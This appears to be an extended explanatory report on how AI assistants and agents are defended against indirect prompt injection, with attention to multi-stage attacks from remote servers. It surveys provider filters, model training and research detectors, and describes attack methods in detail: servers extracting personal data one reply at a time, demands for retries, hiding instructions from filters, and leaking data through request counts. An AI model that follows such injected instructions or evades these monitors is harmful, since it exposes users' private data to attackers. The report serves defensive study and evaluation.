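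Anthropic recommends a related method to developers: putting outside text in JSON, a structured data format. JSON encoding escapes characters such as quotation marks, so text in an email can't end its field early and make the next line look like it came from the developer.

All of these methods leave the injection in place, so the model still receives it and might follow it. The system must also identify which text came from outside. In Reprompt, a system that marked only tool results would have marked the server's replies but not the first prompt, which arrived as the user's message.

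### Training the model to ignore embedded orders

Providers also train the main model to resist injections. Anthropic uses reinforcement learning, rewarding Claude for identifying injections in simulated web pages and refusing to follow them, even when they sound official or urgent. Anthropic also trains Claude to be sceptical of instructions in tool results, so it tells developers never to put third-party text in a system prompt or an ordinary user message.

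According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, OpenAI trains a language model to act as the attacker and look for injections that unfold over long, multi-step workflows. When the attacker model finds a new class of successful attacks, OpenAI trains the agent's model to resist them. Tests over long workflows are more relevant to remote-server attacks than tests with a single hostile page.

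The main model has an advantage over a separate detector because it already has the user's request and the earlier turns in its context. But retraining a large model takes time. OpenAI says its separate monitors complement training because it can update them quickly to block newly discovered attacks.

### What providers deploy in 2026

All four companies combine detection with model training or other protections, but they disclose different amounts of detail.

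Microsoft's detector for developers is Prompt Shields, a classifier trained on known injection techniques in several languages. (The network gateway feature described earlier has almost the same name.) Microsoft lists four points where its guardrails for AI applications can scan text: the user's input, the agent's tool call, the tool's response and the final output. Scanning at the two tool-related points is in preview and works only for agents. Since the server's instructions arrive in tool responses, developers who scan only user input and final output would miss them.

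A remote server can supply text through tool metadata as well as tool responses, and Microsoft (2026) also recommends using Prompt Shields to inspect that metadata. This could catch hostile tool descriptions like the Deadbugz server's, which reached the agent separately from the tools' results.

Microsoft also filters email before an assistant reads it. *MC1422060* (2026) announced that Defender for Office 365, Microsoft's email security product, quarantines messages that it flags with high confidence as containing an injection. Microsoft turned this on by default in July 2026 for customers on its higher-tier plans. The filter could stop an attack that starts with an email, as ShadowLeak did, but it doesn't inspect replies from a server that the assistant contacts later.

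*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google protects Workspace, its suite of office software, with trained classifiers, language models instructed to detect attacks, and fixed rules. Google also trains Gemini to ignore embedded instructions. When Google discovers a new attack, it generates variants to retrain the classifiers and sets some aside for testing. Because retraining is slower than adding a simple rule, staff can use a rule to block the attack in the meantime. Google sensibly measures what each defence adds by running simulated attacks with and without it, but Gavish gives no success rates.

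OpenAI runs several automated monitors to identify and block injections but warns against relying on them. *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (OpenAI, 2026) says that systems that classify incoming text as malicious or normal usually miss fully developed attacks. According to OpenAI, most attacks it knows of on ChatGPT fail because the assistant is trained to refuse, and a separate check on outgoing information handles some of the rest.

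Anthropic makes the clearest statement about coverage, saying that for its browser agent it scans all untrusted content that enters the model's context and uses classifiers to flag possible injections. The classifiers look for injections in hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive buttons or menus, as well as in ordinary text. But Anthropic tells users of Claude in Chrome that the product "still carries inherent risks".

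Providers respond to a detected attack in different ways. Anthropic's browser classifiers adjust Claude's behaviour, and its classifiers for agents that control a computer steer Claude to ask the user for confirmation. Microsoft leaves it to the developer, who must block the prompt or take some other defensive action. These responses are milder than ending the session, which matters a lot when the attacker can try again.

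### Why the filter has to check every reply

Suppose an attack needs five replies from a server, and a filter catches 70% of hostile replies. Each reply then has a 30% chance of getting through. If the filter checks every reply, ends the session when it catches one, and has the same chance each time regardless of earlier results, the chance of completing all five stages is:

0.3⁵ = 0.00243, or about 0.24%

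The result is much worse if the filter skips some replies.

| Replies the filter checks | Chance that all five get through |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| The first only | 30% |
| Any three | 2.7% |
| All five | 0.24% |

Checking only the first reply would repeat the mistake Varonis suspected in Copilot, whose safeguard on outgoing addresses apparently covered only the first request.

The 0.24% figure is the chance that all five stages succeed, but an attacker can steal something without completing them all. If each accepted reply makes the assistant send one item, the attacker gets at least one item in 30% of sessions and at least two in 9%. An attacker who could obtain everything with a single reply would therefore do better to send just one. Splitting an attack into stages makes sense only if it makes each reply harder to detect, or if the server needs the earlier answers.

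If the filter blocks a hostile reply but lets the session continue, and the assistant asks the server again, each stage takes about 3.3 requests on average (1/0.3), so all five take about 17. With 30 requests, the attack would finish about 97% of the time. The same detector could therefore stop almost every attack or almost none, depending on whether retries are allowed. Reprompt's first prompt told Copilot to start again if anything blocked it, so a provider should expect attackers to ask for retries.

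Ending the session doesn't help much if something starts another one. An agent with a planted instruction to contact a server every 30 minutes gives the attacker 48 new sessions a day. Even if an attack had only a 0.24% chance of finishing in each session, it would have about an 11% chance of finishing at least once in a day and about 97% in 30 days. So the filter needs to trigger an investigation, or at least stop the agent from contacting the same server in later sessions.

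### Why the replies are not independent

These calculations assume that the filter catches or misses each reply independently. But all the replies come from the same attacker and pass through the same detector, which probably makes similar mistakes on similar text.

If 30% of attackers write in a style that the filter always misses, and the filter always catches the rest, it still catches 70% of replies on average. But those attackers complete all five stages every time, so 30% of attacks succeed. That is over 120 times the 0.24% that would succeed if the filter had an independent 30% chance of missing each reply.

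Similar mistakes can also help the defender. If a classifier gives the same text the same score every time, resending a blocked reply unchanged will never work, so the 17-request estimate is too optimistic for an attacker who does this. An attacker who rewrites the reply after each failure could do much better.

A remote server is well suited to this kind of learning. When the assistant requests the next address, the attacker can infer that the server's last reply got through. If no request follows, the filter may have blocked the reply, or the model may have refused. The attacker can try another wording on the next victim, or practise beforehand on their own account with the assistant. With an open-source classifier such as PromptGuard-2, they can test wordings on their own computer without alerting anyone.

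The independence assumption can be very misleading, as shown by test results that Anthropic published in February 2026 and VentureBeat reported. When Claude Opus 4.6 controlled a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would reach about 79% after eight attempts and nearly 100% after 200. The measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, evidently because some scenarios were much easier to attack than others.

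### The cost of false alarms

Checking every response also makes the filter more likely to interrupt a harmless task. With a 1% false positive rate per response, a harmless task with 50 responses has about a 39% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of triggering at least one alarm. The table shows how this chance changes with the false positive rate and the number of responses, again assuming that responses are independent.

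| False positive rate per response | 10 responses | 50 responses | 200 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% |

If harmless tasks each fetch 50 responses, the filter can wrongly flag only about one response in 5,000 if it is to interrupt no more than 1% of those tasks. Developers can lower the false positive rate by raising the threshold for flagging a response, but the filter then misses more attacks.

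This makes ending the session on every alarm impractical unless the detector is very precise. Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* lists blocked legitimate actions and added delay among the drawbacks of its layered approach. A provider could use two thresholds, blocking a response at a moderate score and ending the session only at a high one. A careful attacker would then aim for moderate scores, so the provider would also need to limit retries.

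Some users also get more false alarms than others. A person who asks for recipes may rarely see one, while a security researcher whose agent reads articles about prompt injection could see them constantly. Installation guides are also likely to trigger false alarms, because they contain real instructions for agents. A filter with a low average false positive rate can therefore still be almost unusable for some kinds of work.

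### Replies that look harmless

Content filters work best when hostile text looks different from normal text. A command to ignore all previous instructions and send passwords to a stranger is fairly easy to recognise. But in Reprompt, the server's second request was for the user's city and country, which many honest websites also need to show a weather forecast or the nearest shop.

As with first prompts, a filter that checks only the text can't distinguish a hostile reply from an identical honest one. It can more easily flag Reprompt's later requests for everything Copilot had learned about the user and for a summary of the last conversation, but by then the server already has the user's name, time and location. Combining weak signs from several turns might reveal the attack sooner.

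OpenAI compares detecting a well-developed injection with detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. In its example, which appears to be the ShadowLeak email, the attacker tells the assistant that it is authorised to submit an employee's name and address to a compliance system. The text is not obviously malicious. To catch it, a filter would need information missing from the email, either that the compliance system doesn't exist or that the company never uses it in this way.

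OpenAI says the email worked 50% of the time in testing with a particular user request, but doesn't say how many tests it ran. That is lower than Radware's 100%, perhaps because the two companies tested different versions, but it is still high for an attack that the sender can repeat with a new email.

An attacker can also hide an instruction from a filter by encoding it in a form that the main model can decode but the filter doesn't.

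### Evidence from adaptive attacks

A filter may do well on a fixed collection of old injections because its developers trained it on similar examples. But real attackers can study the finished filter before writing an injection, and an attack designed with knowledge of the defence it faces is called adaptive. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injections.

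Microsoft's LLMail-Inject challenge also invited people to attack defences adaptively. More than 800 people took part, and the resulting public dataset contains over 370,000 prompts. The dataset gives developers many more examples to train on, but attackers can study it too.

Anthropic's tests of its browser agent separate the effect of the model from that of the safeguards around it. The company used an automated attacker that combined techniques known to work and had 100 attempts in each test environment. The table shows the share of individual attacks that succeeded. The models date from 2025, so the comparison between columns is more useful now than the rates.

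| Model | No safeguards | Original safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The original safeguards barely helped Opus 4.5, while the improved ones stopped at least 80% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against each model. The improvements included better classifiers and a better response after detection, so the results don't show how much each contributed. They do show that the protection a filter adds can range from very little to a lot.

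The rates are also per attack, and an attacker can try many times. If each attempt had an independent 1.4% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 76% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because successes tend to cluster in the weaker environments, as they did in the Opus 4.6 test. Anthropic itself says that a 1% success rate is still a meaningful risk.

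Safeguards made less difference in the Opus 4.6 test, where the attacker had 200 attempts. They reduced the rate of success within those attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. The browser tests measured different things and used a different kind of agent, but the Opus 4.6 result is more relevant when an attacker can keep trying.

### Current success rates

Newer models resist injections better, at least in coding tests. Digital Applied (2026) reports figures from Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests. Adaptive attacks on coding agents succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5 and 2.09% of the time against the earlier Claude Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario.

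The 0.41% figure is more reassuring if it counts scenarios rather than individual attempts. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, an attacker would almost always fail. If it is the share of individual attempts that worked, an attacker making 200 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 56% of the time, or less often if successes cluster.

OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections but only 97.13% of indirect ones, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). Injections in text fetched from a server are indirect, so the relevant failure rate is 2.87%, almost 300 times the rate for direct injections. If each hostile reply had that chance of succeeding, an attacker with 50 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 77% of the time. The 2.87% rate can't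 be compared directly with Fable 5's 0.41%, because the two companies used different tests.

Even results from the same company can be hard to compare. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test in February, but the later Opus 4.8 had a 2.09% failure rate in June. Anthropic may have made the attacks stronger between the two tests, so the higher rate doesn't necessarily mean the newer model was weaker. Results also depend on the type of agent, since Opus 4.6 often failed when it controlled a graphical interface.

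These figures already describe slightly older models. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) in November, the same month that Anthropic released Fable 5.2.

Results from outside the labs suggest that no provider has solved the problem. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, tests models on long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. It reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon, for which it says no other known benchmark has recorded a successful attack. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses. The benchmark also measures the models themselves, so a provider's filter might stop some of these attacks.

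How many attacks a filter would stop depends on whether the filter and the model fail on the same replies. If a model follows 2.87% of hostile replies and a filter independently misses 30%, only about 0.9% get past both. But the filter may also miss the polite, plausible requests that the model tends to follow. In the worst case, it misses every reply that the model follows, and the attack success rate stays at 2.87%.

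## Detecting the attack from the sequence of turns

A filter that judges each reply separately can miss an attack whose replies look harmless, as Reprompt's first few did. A detector that keeps the session's history could check whether the server is collecting personal details one at a time through web addresses that the assistant has to fill in, which few legitimate websites do.

Researchers have tried adding up risk scores from each turn, rerunning the agent to find out what caused an action, and measuring how the model's internal state changes during the session.

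### Adding up risk scores

*Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) gives a scoring formula for a proxy, a program that sits between an application and the model and reads every request. Because the proxy uses fixed rules instead of a language model, it runs in microseconds, and an attacker can't get a wrong verdict by giving it instructions.

The proxy compares each user message and tool result with a list of suspicious phrases, sorted into categories. A phrase meant to give the model a new role adds 0.5 to the turn's score, an order to remember something for later adds 0.4, and a claim that an administrator has given permission adds 0.3. The maximum for a turn is 1.

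An obvious way to combine the turns is a weighted average that counts later turns more heavily. With turn scores s₁ to sₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ, it is:

average = (w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

A weighted average of turn scores can never exceed the highest score. If every turn scores 0.5, the average is 0.5 whether the session has two turns or twenty. If the proxy blocks sessions at 0.7, an attacker can keep sending such turns indefinitely without being blocked.

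Corll's formula starts from the highest score and adds to it:

score = peak + 0.45 × m + 0.15 × (c − 1) + b

Here, peak is the highest turn score, m is the share of turns that match any phrase, and c is the number of different categories matched. The bonus b is 0.2 if the scores rise over at least three turns in a row, and 0.7 if the user keeps sending nearly the same message. The proxy caps the total at 1 and blocks the request if the total is 0.7 or above.

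| Scores of four turns | Categories | Weighted average | Corll's score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0.3 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.41 | Allowed |
| 0, 0.3, 0, 0.5 | 2 | 0.23 | 0.88 | Blocked |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.95 | Blocked |

The formula only partly fixes the problem with averages. Because m is a share, twenty suspicious turns out of twenty score the same as four out of four, and harmless turns lower the score. If an attacker uses only phrases worth 0.3 and the session opens with one harmless turn, seven suspicious turns can follow before the eighth reaches the threshold. A remote server decides how many replies to send, so it can easily add harmless ones.

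Corll tested the formula on 588 attacks and 10,066 harmless conversations. The formula caught 534 of the attacks, or 90.8%, and wrongly flagged 121 harmless conversations, or 1.20%. Of the 54 attacks it missed, 39 used only low-scoring phrases and 15 began with harmless turns.

These attacks were jailbreak prompts, not server replies. Corll wrote nine of them by hand and assembled the other 579 from sentences in WildJailbreak, a public collection of jailbreak prompts. Most of the harmless conversations were real ChatGPT sessions. The artificial attacks made the result sensitive to the settings. When lower values replaced the 0.45 in the formula, the detection rate rose from 77.4% at 0.375 to 89.8% at 0.400, because a group of attacks built from 0.3 phrases crossed the threshold together.

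Even if the rates held for real traffic, most alerts would be wrong. Suppose a service handles a million sessions and 100 of them are attacks:

- The detector catches about 91 attacks (100 × 0.908).
- It also flags about 12,000 harmless sessions (999,900 × 0.012).
- Fewer than 1% of the alerts, about one in 130, are correct.

In Corll's test, 81.5% of the alerts were correct, but attacks made up over 5% of the test set. For half of the alerts to be correct in the example, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one false alert per 11,000 harmless sessions. A score like this is therefore more useful for choosing which sessions to examine with a slower method than for blocking sessions.

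### Rerunning the agent to find the cause

Two other defences test how outside content affects the agent's actions, rather than how suspicious the text looks. They check whether the agent would propose the same action without the instructions in the outside content. If it would, the action probably comes from the user's task. Otherwise, the outside content probably caused it.

He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, apply this test to every tool call:

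1. The agent proposes a call after reading the full history.
2. A second model rewrites the outside content to weaken any orders in it. It turns structured data into ordinary sentences, and "You should send the report" becomes a statement that the text says the report should be sent.
3. The agent faces the same step again, with the same past actions but the rewritten content.
4. If the agent proposes the same call, AttriGuard runs it. If it proposes the same tool with different inputs, a judge model decides whether the original call fits the user's task.
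5. Otherwise, AttriGuard blocks the call and returns an empty result with a warning, and the agent carries on.

In the paper's example, an agent reads a web page that contains an injection and proposes sending a message. When the agent runs again on the rewritten page, it no longer proposes the message, so AttriGuard blocks the call. In a harmless version, the agent proposes the same command to save some text in both runs, so AttriGuard allows it.

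The rewritten content is used only for checking. When He and colleagues made the agent work from it directly, the agent's completion rate on harmless tasks fell from 70.6% to 61.8%, because rewriting also damages details the agent needs.

*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) runs its test after each tool result, before the agent acts on it. It saves the state of the session and reruns the step without executing any tools. In one rerun, it replaces the user's request with a fixed question about whether the outside content is trying to control the agent, and has the model quote the passages responsible. It then removes those passages from a copy of the content, restores the user's request and checks whether the agent still proposes the same action.

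In one of the paper's attacks, a user wants to schedule a lunch. An event description in the calendar contains instructions for the agent to read the user's unread email, forward it to the attacker and delete the sent message.

| Tool result | Action the agent proposes next | Does it propose this without the injected text? | AgentSentry's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up a contact | Yes | Allow |
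| 2 | Create the lunch event | Yes | Allow |
| 3 | Read unread email | No | Withhold |

AgentSentry detects the injected text from the start but doesn't intervene while the agent is still doing what the user asked. At the third step, it withholds the email request and continues from the cleaned content. The agent then finishes the task without touching the email.

AgentSentry also checks whether the agent's actions have come to depend less on the user and more on outside content over the last three tool results. It also stores the actions called for in recent injections, so it can recognise one that the agent proposes a few steps later.

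Both defences need control of the program that runs the agent, but not access to the model's internals. A developer whose coding agent calls a remote model could use either defence, but a company whose employees use Copilot could not, because Microsoft runs that program.

### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a test suite in which agents carry out office, travel, banking and Slack tasks, and some tool results contain injections. Zhang and colleagues ran both defences on 949 attacks and 97 harmless tasks. The table shows their results for two of the three models they tested, with attack results averaged over three styles of injection.

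| Model and defence | Harmless tasks completed | Harmless tasks wrongly interrupted | User's task completed safely under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, none | 78.4% | 0% | 50.4% | 26.2% |
| GPT-4o, AttriGuard | 73.2% | 25.8% | 72.3% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, AgentSentry | 76.3% | 2.1% | 74.1% | 0% |
| Qwen3-Max, none | 85.6% | 0% | 57.7% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3-Max, AttriGuard | 76.3% | 23.7% | 74.9% | 7.3% |
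| Qwen3-Max, AgentSentry | 80.4% | 4.1% | 82.5% | 0% |

These models are old by late 2026, so the differences between rows are more informative than the rates. Zero successes in 949 attacks is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%.

He and colleagues report better results for AttriGuard, with no successful attacks on any of four models. The two teams used different models, and He and colleagues removed 62 attacks they considered outside AttriGuard's purpose. Zhang and colleagues were also testing a competitor to their own system. An independent comparison would help settle the difference.

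Much of AgentSentry's usefulness comes from letting the agent continue after an alarm. On the office tasks, agents using Qwen3-Max completed 92.3% of users' tasks under attack. A version of AgentSentry that stopped the task at every alarm still blocked all the attacks, but completion fell to 55.4%. An unnecessary alarm also does less harm if the agent can continue.

The reruns add time and expense. AgentSentry increased the average time for a harmless task from 17 to 38 seconds and used 2.5 times as many tokens. AttriGuard roughly tripled the running time in tests under attack and doubled token use on one of two models. Most of the extra time and tokens would go to sessions with no attack. A provider could rerun only risky steps, such as sending data or contacting an unfamiliar server, though an attacker might then try to make a risky step look routine.

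### Long tasks and attackers who adapt

Most AgentDojo attacks take effect soon after the agent reads them. Zhang and colleagues therefore built 96 longer attacks, in which the agent handled between 3 and 24 documents or other items. Some attacks took effect only after a trigger, some planted instructions in memory, and others spread an instruction over several sources. AgentSentry let 11 attacks succeed and wrongly intervened in 9 of 96 harmless tasks, and it did worse on longer tasks. AttriGuard, which checks each call separately, let 71 attacks succeed.

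Half of these attacks changed who received a message. The other half kept the recipient the user had approved but made the agent read too much data first and include it in the message. Without AgentSentry's three-step trend, the number of attacks of this second kind that succeeded rose from 7 to 43 out of 48. Removing the trend changed the outcome of only one attack on the recipient. An attack that gathers data gradually can therefore be visible in the sequence of turns even when each step passes its own test.

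Attackers can also design their text around these defences. Zhang and colleagues wrote 36 variations aimed at particular parts of AgentSentry. Only 19 worked on an undefended agent, and AgentSentry stopped 17 of those. In the other two, the injection presented the attacker's address as an ordinary fact, such as a contact's email address. It gave no order, so AgentSentry had nothing to remove. With so few cases, the true success rate of such attacks could be from about 1% to 33%.

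He et al. tested AttriGuard against an automated attacker designed with knowledge of how the defence worked. The attacker rewrote its injection after each failure and had 200 attempts at each of 61 AgentDojo cases. It succeeded in 4 cases (7%) with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 6 (10%) with Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 25% to 82% of cases against the other defences tested. Allowing 500 attempts per case on Gemini produced no more successes against AttriGuard.

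The few successful attacks all got the agent to visit a particular website, which is a serious concern because a remote-server attack needs such a visit to begin. The attacker only had to hint that more information was available there, since an agent may reasonably open a page that could help with its task. AttriGuard then classified the visit as consistent with the user's request and allowed it.

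### Changes in the model's internal state

A model's activations may show that a session is going wrong before its actions do. Microsoft's TaskTracker, mentioned earlier, looks for such signs. Two newer methods measure how the activations change from turn to turn.

Das and Fioretto (2026), in *NEUROFILTER*, call this change "activation velocity". Let aₜ be the activations at one layer of the model after turn t, written as a long list of numbers. The velocity is the difference from the previous turn:

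vₜ = aₜ − aₜ₋₁

The researchers use labelled conversations to find a direction w in which activations tend to move during an attack. The product vₜ·w is positive when a turn moves the model in that direction and negative when it moves the model away. NeuroFilter adds these products over the session:

Cₜ = v₁·w + v₂·w + … + vₜ·w

If the total exceeds a threshold, the system refuses before the model writes its answer. The intermediate activations in the sum cancel, leaving Cₜ = (aₜ − a₀)·w, so the total depends only on the initial and current activations. Earlier turns still affect the total, because the model computes its current activations from the whole conversation.

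Das and Fioretto tested whether an assistant would reveal private details to someone who shouldn't have them, such as medical information to an insurance agent who doesn't need it. In 20-turn conversations, NeuroFilter detected every attack within three turns on three models. It took about 0.06 milliseconds per turn. However, the researchers had only 80 conversations and used half for training. The remaining 40 are too few to establish a false positive rate close to the one in 11,000 from the earlier example.

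A larger test more closely resembles a chain of small requests. It used 450 attacks, each splitting a forbidden question into several harmless-looking ones, and 450 harmless conversations. NeuroFilter classified more than 80% of conversations correctly after three turns, and its accuracy peaked above 90%.

The direction w also depends on what the attacker wants. In the same model, the directions for protecting insurance details and calendar details were almost unrelated. A general detector for harmful requests never classified more than 65% of the insurance prompts correctly, while guessing would get about half right. A provider might therefore need a separate detector for each kind of private data, and would have to retrain them when the model changes.

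*Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to agents that use tools. Its system, DART, measures the change in the model's representations after each user message or tool result, so it could in principle score every reply from an attacker's server. Like NeuroFilter, it adds up the changes along a learned direction.

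Wang and colleagues found that simple addition can hide a short attack, because harmless turns also move the activations and these movements can add up. Harmless turns move them partly because the conversation gets longer and partly because tool results differ from user messages. Before using its direction, DART therefore removes from it the average movement in harmless sessions and the main ways those sessions vary.

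The researchers tested DART on six models, with 40 attacks and 40 harmless sessions per model in each of two benchmarks. In ASEval, about a quarter of the turns in an attack contain an injected instruction. The correction raised DART's detection rate on this benchmark from 7–40% to 60–85%, depending on the model, with no false alarms. The actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 7%, because each model was tested on only 40 harmless sessions. In MT-AgentRisk, where the user splits a harmful task over several messages, DART caught every attack but also flagged an average of 12% of harmless sessions.

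When DART raises an alarm, it identifies the turn that moved the model furthest and adds a reminder not to carry out that step. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 97% to 52% on ASEval and from 84% to 25% on MT-AgentRisk. Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model's final response didn't refuse, so these figures don't show how often data would have leaked.

The reminder sometimes helped attacks succeed, because it quotes the suspicious text and some small models treated the quotation as a new instruction. On one set of data-theft attacks, the success rate against Qwen3-8B rose from 33% to 87%, even though DART had detected the attacks. Blocking the next tool call would avoid this problem but would interrupt more harmless work.

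DART was less consistent on AgentDojo's Slack tasks. It caught an average of 70% of the attacks that would have succeeded, with a range of 25% to 100% across the six models, and wrongly flagged 14% of harmless runs.

Both methods require access to the model's activations. For a closed model such as the one behind ChatGPT, normally only the AI provider has that access. A company can also use the methods if it runs an open-weight model on its own computers, as both research teams did. Security software on the user's device can't use them, because the provider doesn't send activations with the answer.

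### A chain of small, plausible requests

Suppose a server asks an assistant for the user's time, then their city, then a summary of their last conversation, each time in polite, ordinary language.

Corll's formula would probably give this chain a score of zero, since none of the requests has to contain a phrase on the list. Corll tested it on two sets of innocently worded attacks and it caught none of them. He left them out of the main results because he considered them beyond what phrase matching can do. By default, the proxy also doesn't calculate a score until a conversation has two user messages, so it might never score an attack like Reprompt, where the victim clicks once and the server supplies the rest.

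The outcome of the causal tests depends on where the first prompt is. If it is in a web page and orders the assistant to contact the server, the assistant should no longer make the visit when that order is removed or weakened. The defence could then stop the attack before the server sends its first reply. If the page only hints that the server has useful information, AttriGuard's failures suggest that the visit could go ahead. The defence would still test each later request, and the user's task would not easily explain a request for the last conversation.

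If the first prompt arrives as the user's message, as in Reprompt, the causal tests can't use that message as a reference point. It tells the assistant to follow whatever the server returns, so each new request appears to have the user's support. Both teams exclude this situation. Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker can't control the user's request, and He and colleagues exclude cases where the user hands a decision over to outside content, such as asking an agent to complete a to-do list that an attacker can edit. The tests have the same difficulty with honest requests to follow an online setup guide.

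Activations are the most promising way to recognise the chain, because they don't depend on particular phrases or on an honest user message. NeuroFilter's results on split-up questions suggest that a model can represent the overall aim of a series of harmless-looking requests. But together those questions concerned subjects such as crime or hate speech, which models learn to recognise in training. The combination of a time, a city and a conversation summary is less distinctive. A provider would need to train a detector on examples of this kind of data collection, and on harmless sessions in which a website legitimately asks for the same details.

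An attacker can also spread the chain over several sessions. An agent with a planted instruction to check a server every 30 minutes could reveal one detail each time, leaving only one suspicious request in each session's history. All five detectors work mainly within a single session or task. Zhang and colleagues included planted memories in their long tests, but AgentSentry calculates its trend from only the last three tool results.

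A provider could keep a history for each user and server. It might then notice that an assistant had contacted the same unfamiliar address in 20 sessions and sent a different personal detail each time. The provider would have to store more private data for longer, and an attacker could respond by using a new address for each request.

### Tests against a live server

None of these studies tested its method against a remote server that chose each reply after reading the agent's last request.

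| Method | Attacks in the tests | Could the attacker react during a session? |
|---|---|---|
| Peak + Accumulation | Conversations assembled from jailbreak prompts | No |
| AttriGuard | Planted injections, some rewritten by an automated attacker | Only between attempts |
| AgentSentry | Planted injections, including variations aimed at its weaknesses | No |
| NeuroFilter | Prepared conversations and live attacks by language models | Yes, but as the user |
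| DART | Public benchmarks with simulated tools | No |

NeuroFilter's evaluation came closest to testing this kind of attack. Das and Fioretto had GPT-4o mini use three published methods to attack protected assistants, adjusting its messages to their answers. NeuroFilter flagged every attack by two of the methods within five turns when its threshold was set to zero, and within seven when the threshold was chosen from the original conversations. The attacker wrote as a user, so the test doesn't show whether activations shift the same way when the attack comes from fetched pages.

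A suitable test would connect an agent to a server run by the researchers and record what the server received before the alarm. The detection rate alone would not measure this, because a late alarm counts as a success even if the agent has already sent the data.

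## Tracking where instructions and data came from

A request for the user's city can read the same whether a weather site or an attacker's server sends it. Provenance, a record of where a piece of text or data came from, lets a system treat the two requests differently without having to recognise hostile wording. Information-flow control labels data by source and secrecy, and blocks actions that mix the labels in forbidden ways.

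### Integrity and secrecy labels

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives each piece of data two labels. The integrity label is "trusted" or "untrusted", depending on whether an attacker could have written the data. The secrecy label is "public" or "private", or a list of the people who may read the data.

When a model combines data, the result takes the stricter label of each kind:

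- Trusted and untrusted data together are untrusted.
- Public and private data together are private.
- With lists of readers, only people on every list may read the result. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one file, and Ben, Cara and Dev another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both.

It is hard to tell which parts of a prompt influenced a model's answer, so the usual approach is to label the answer as if all of them did. Ordinary program code then checks two rules before each tool call:

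1. **Trusted action:** a consequential action, such as sending a message or changing a password, may go ahead only if the decision to take it came from trusted text.
2. **Permitted flow:** data may leave only if every recipient is allowed to read it.

Costa and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One email tells the agent to send the top message in the mailbox to an attacker. Once the agent has read that email, everything it decides is untrusted, so the first rule blocks the theft but also blocks the summary for the manager.

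Developers can require outgoing data to satisfy both rules or only one. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, let data out if it satisfies either rule. A user can then share a private file with someone new, because the trusted request shows that the user meant to share it. Whether developers require one rule or both matters a great deal in the Reprompt attack.

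### CaMeL

CaMeL, published by Google DeepMind in 2025, avoids blocking the summary by choosing the agent's actions before anything untrusted arrives. *CaMeLoT* (2026), an extension that adds checks on the plan before it runs, describes the original design:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools.
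3. A second, quarantined model reads untrusted text and extracts values from it, such as a date or a name. It can't give the planning model instructions.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and permitted readers.
5. Before each tool call, a policy function checks the inputs and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

The separation guarantees that the planning model alone decides which tools run, in what order and under what conditions. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this control-flow integrity. An injection in an email can change a value the program uses, but it can't add a step. Only the policies in step 5 protect the values, and a developer has to write those policies for each tool.

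CaMeL assumes that the user's request is honest. A program running under it can also leak information without putting it in a message. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives the example of a program that contacts a server once for each unit of a secret number. No request contains the number, but anyone with the server's logs can find it by counting the requests. The ZombieAgent attack on ChatGPT similarly spelled out data through the order in which it had ChatGPT open ready-made addresses.

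### FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built, keeps the usual agent loop, in which the model chooses one step at a time. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the conversation so far, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. For the email summary, the agent can work as follows:

1. It fetches the emails, and FIDES hides their untrusted contents in a variable.
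2. It asks a separate model, which has no tools, to summarise that variable. The summary goes into a second variable.
3. It sends the second variable to the manager.

The planning model never reads the emails, so its decision to send the message stays trusted. The policy can require a trusted recipient while accepting untrusted message text. A malicious email could still distort the summary, but it couldn't change who receives the summary.

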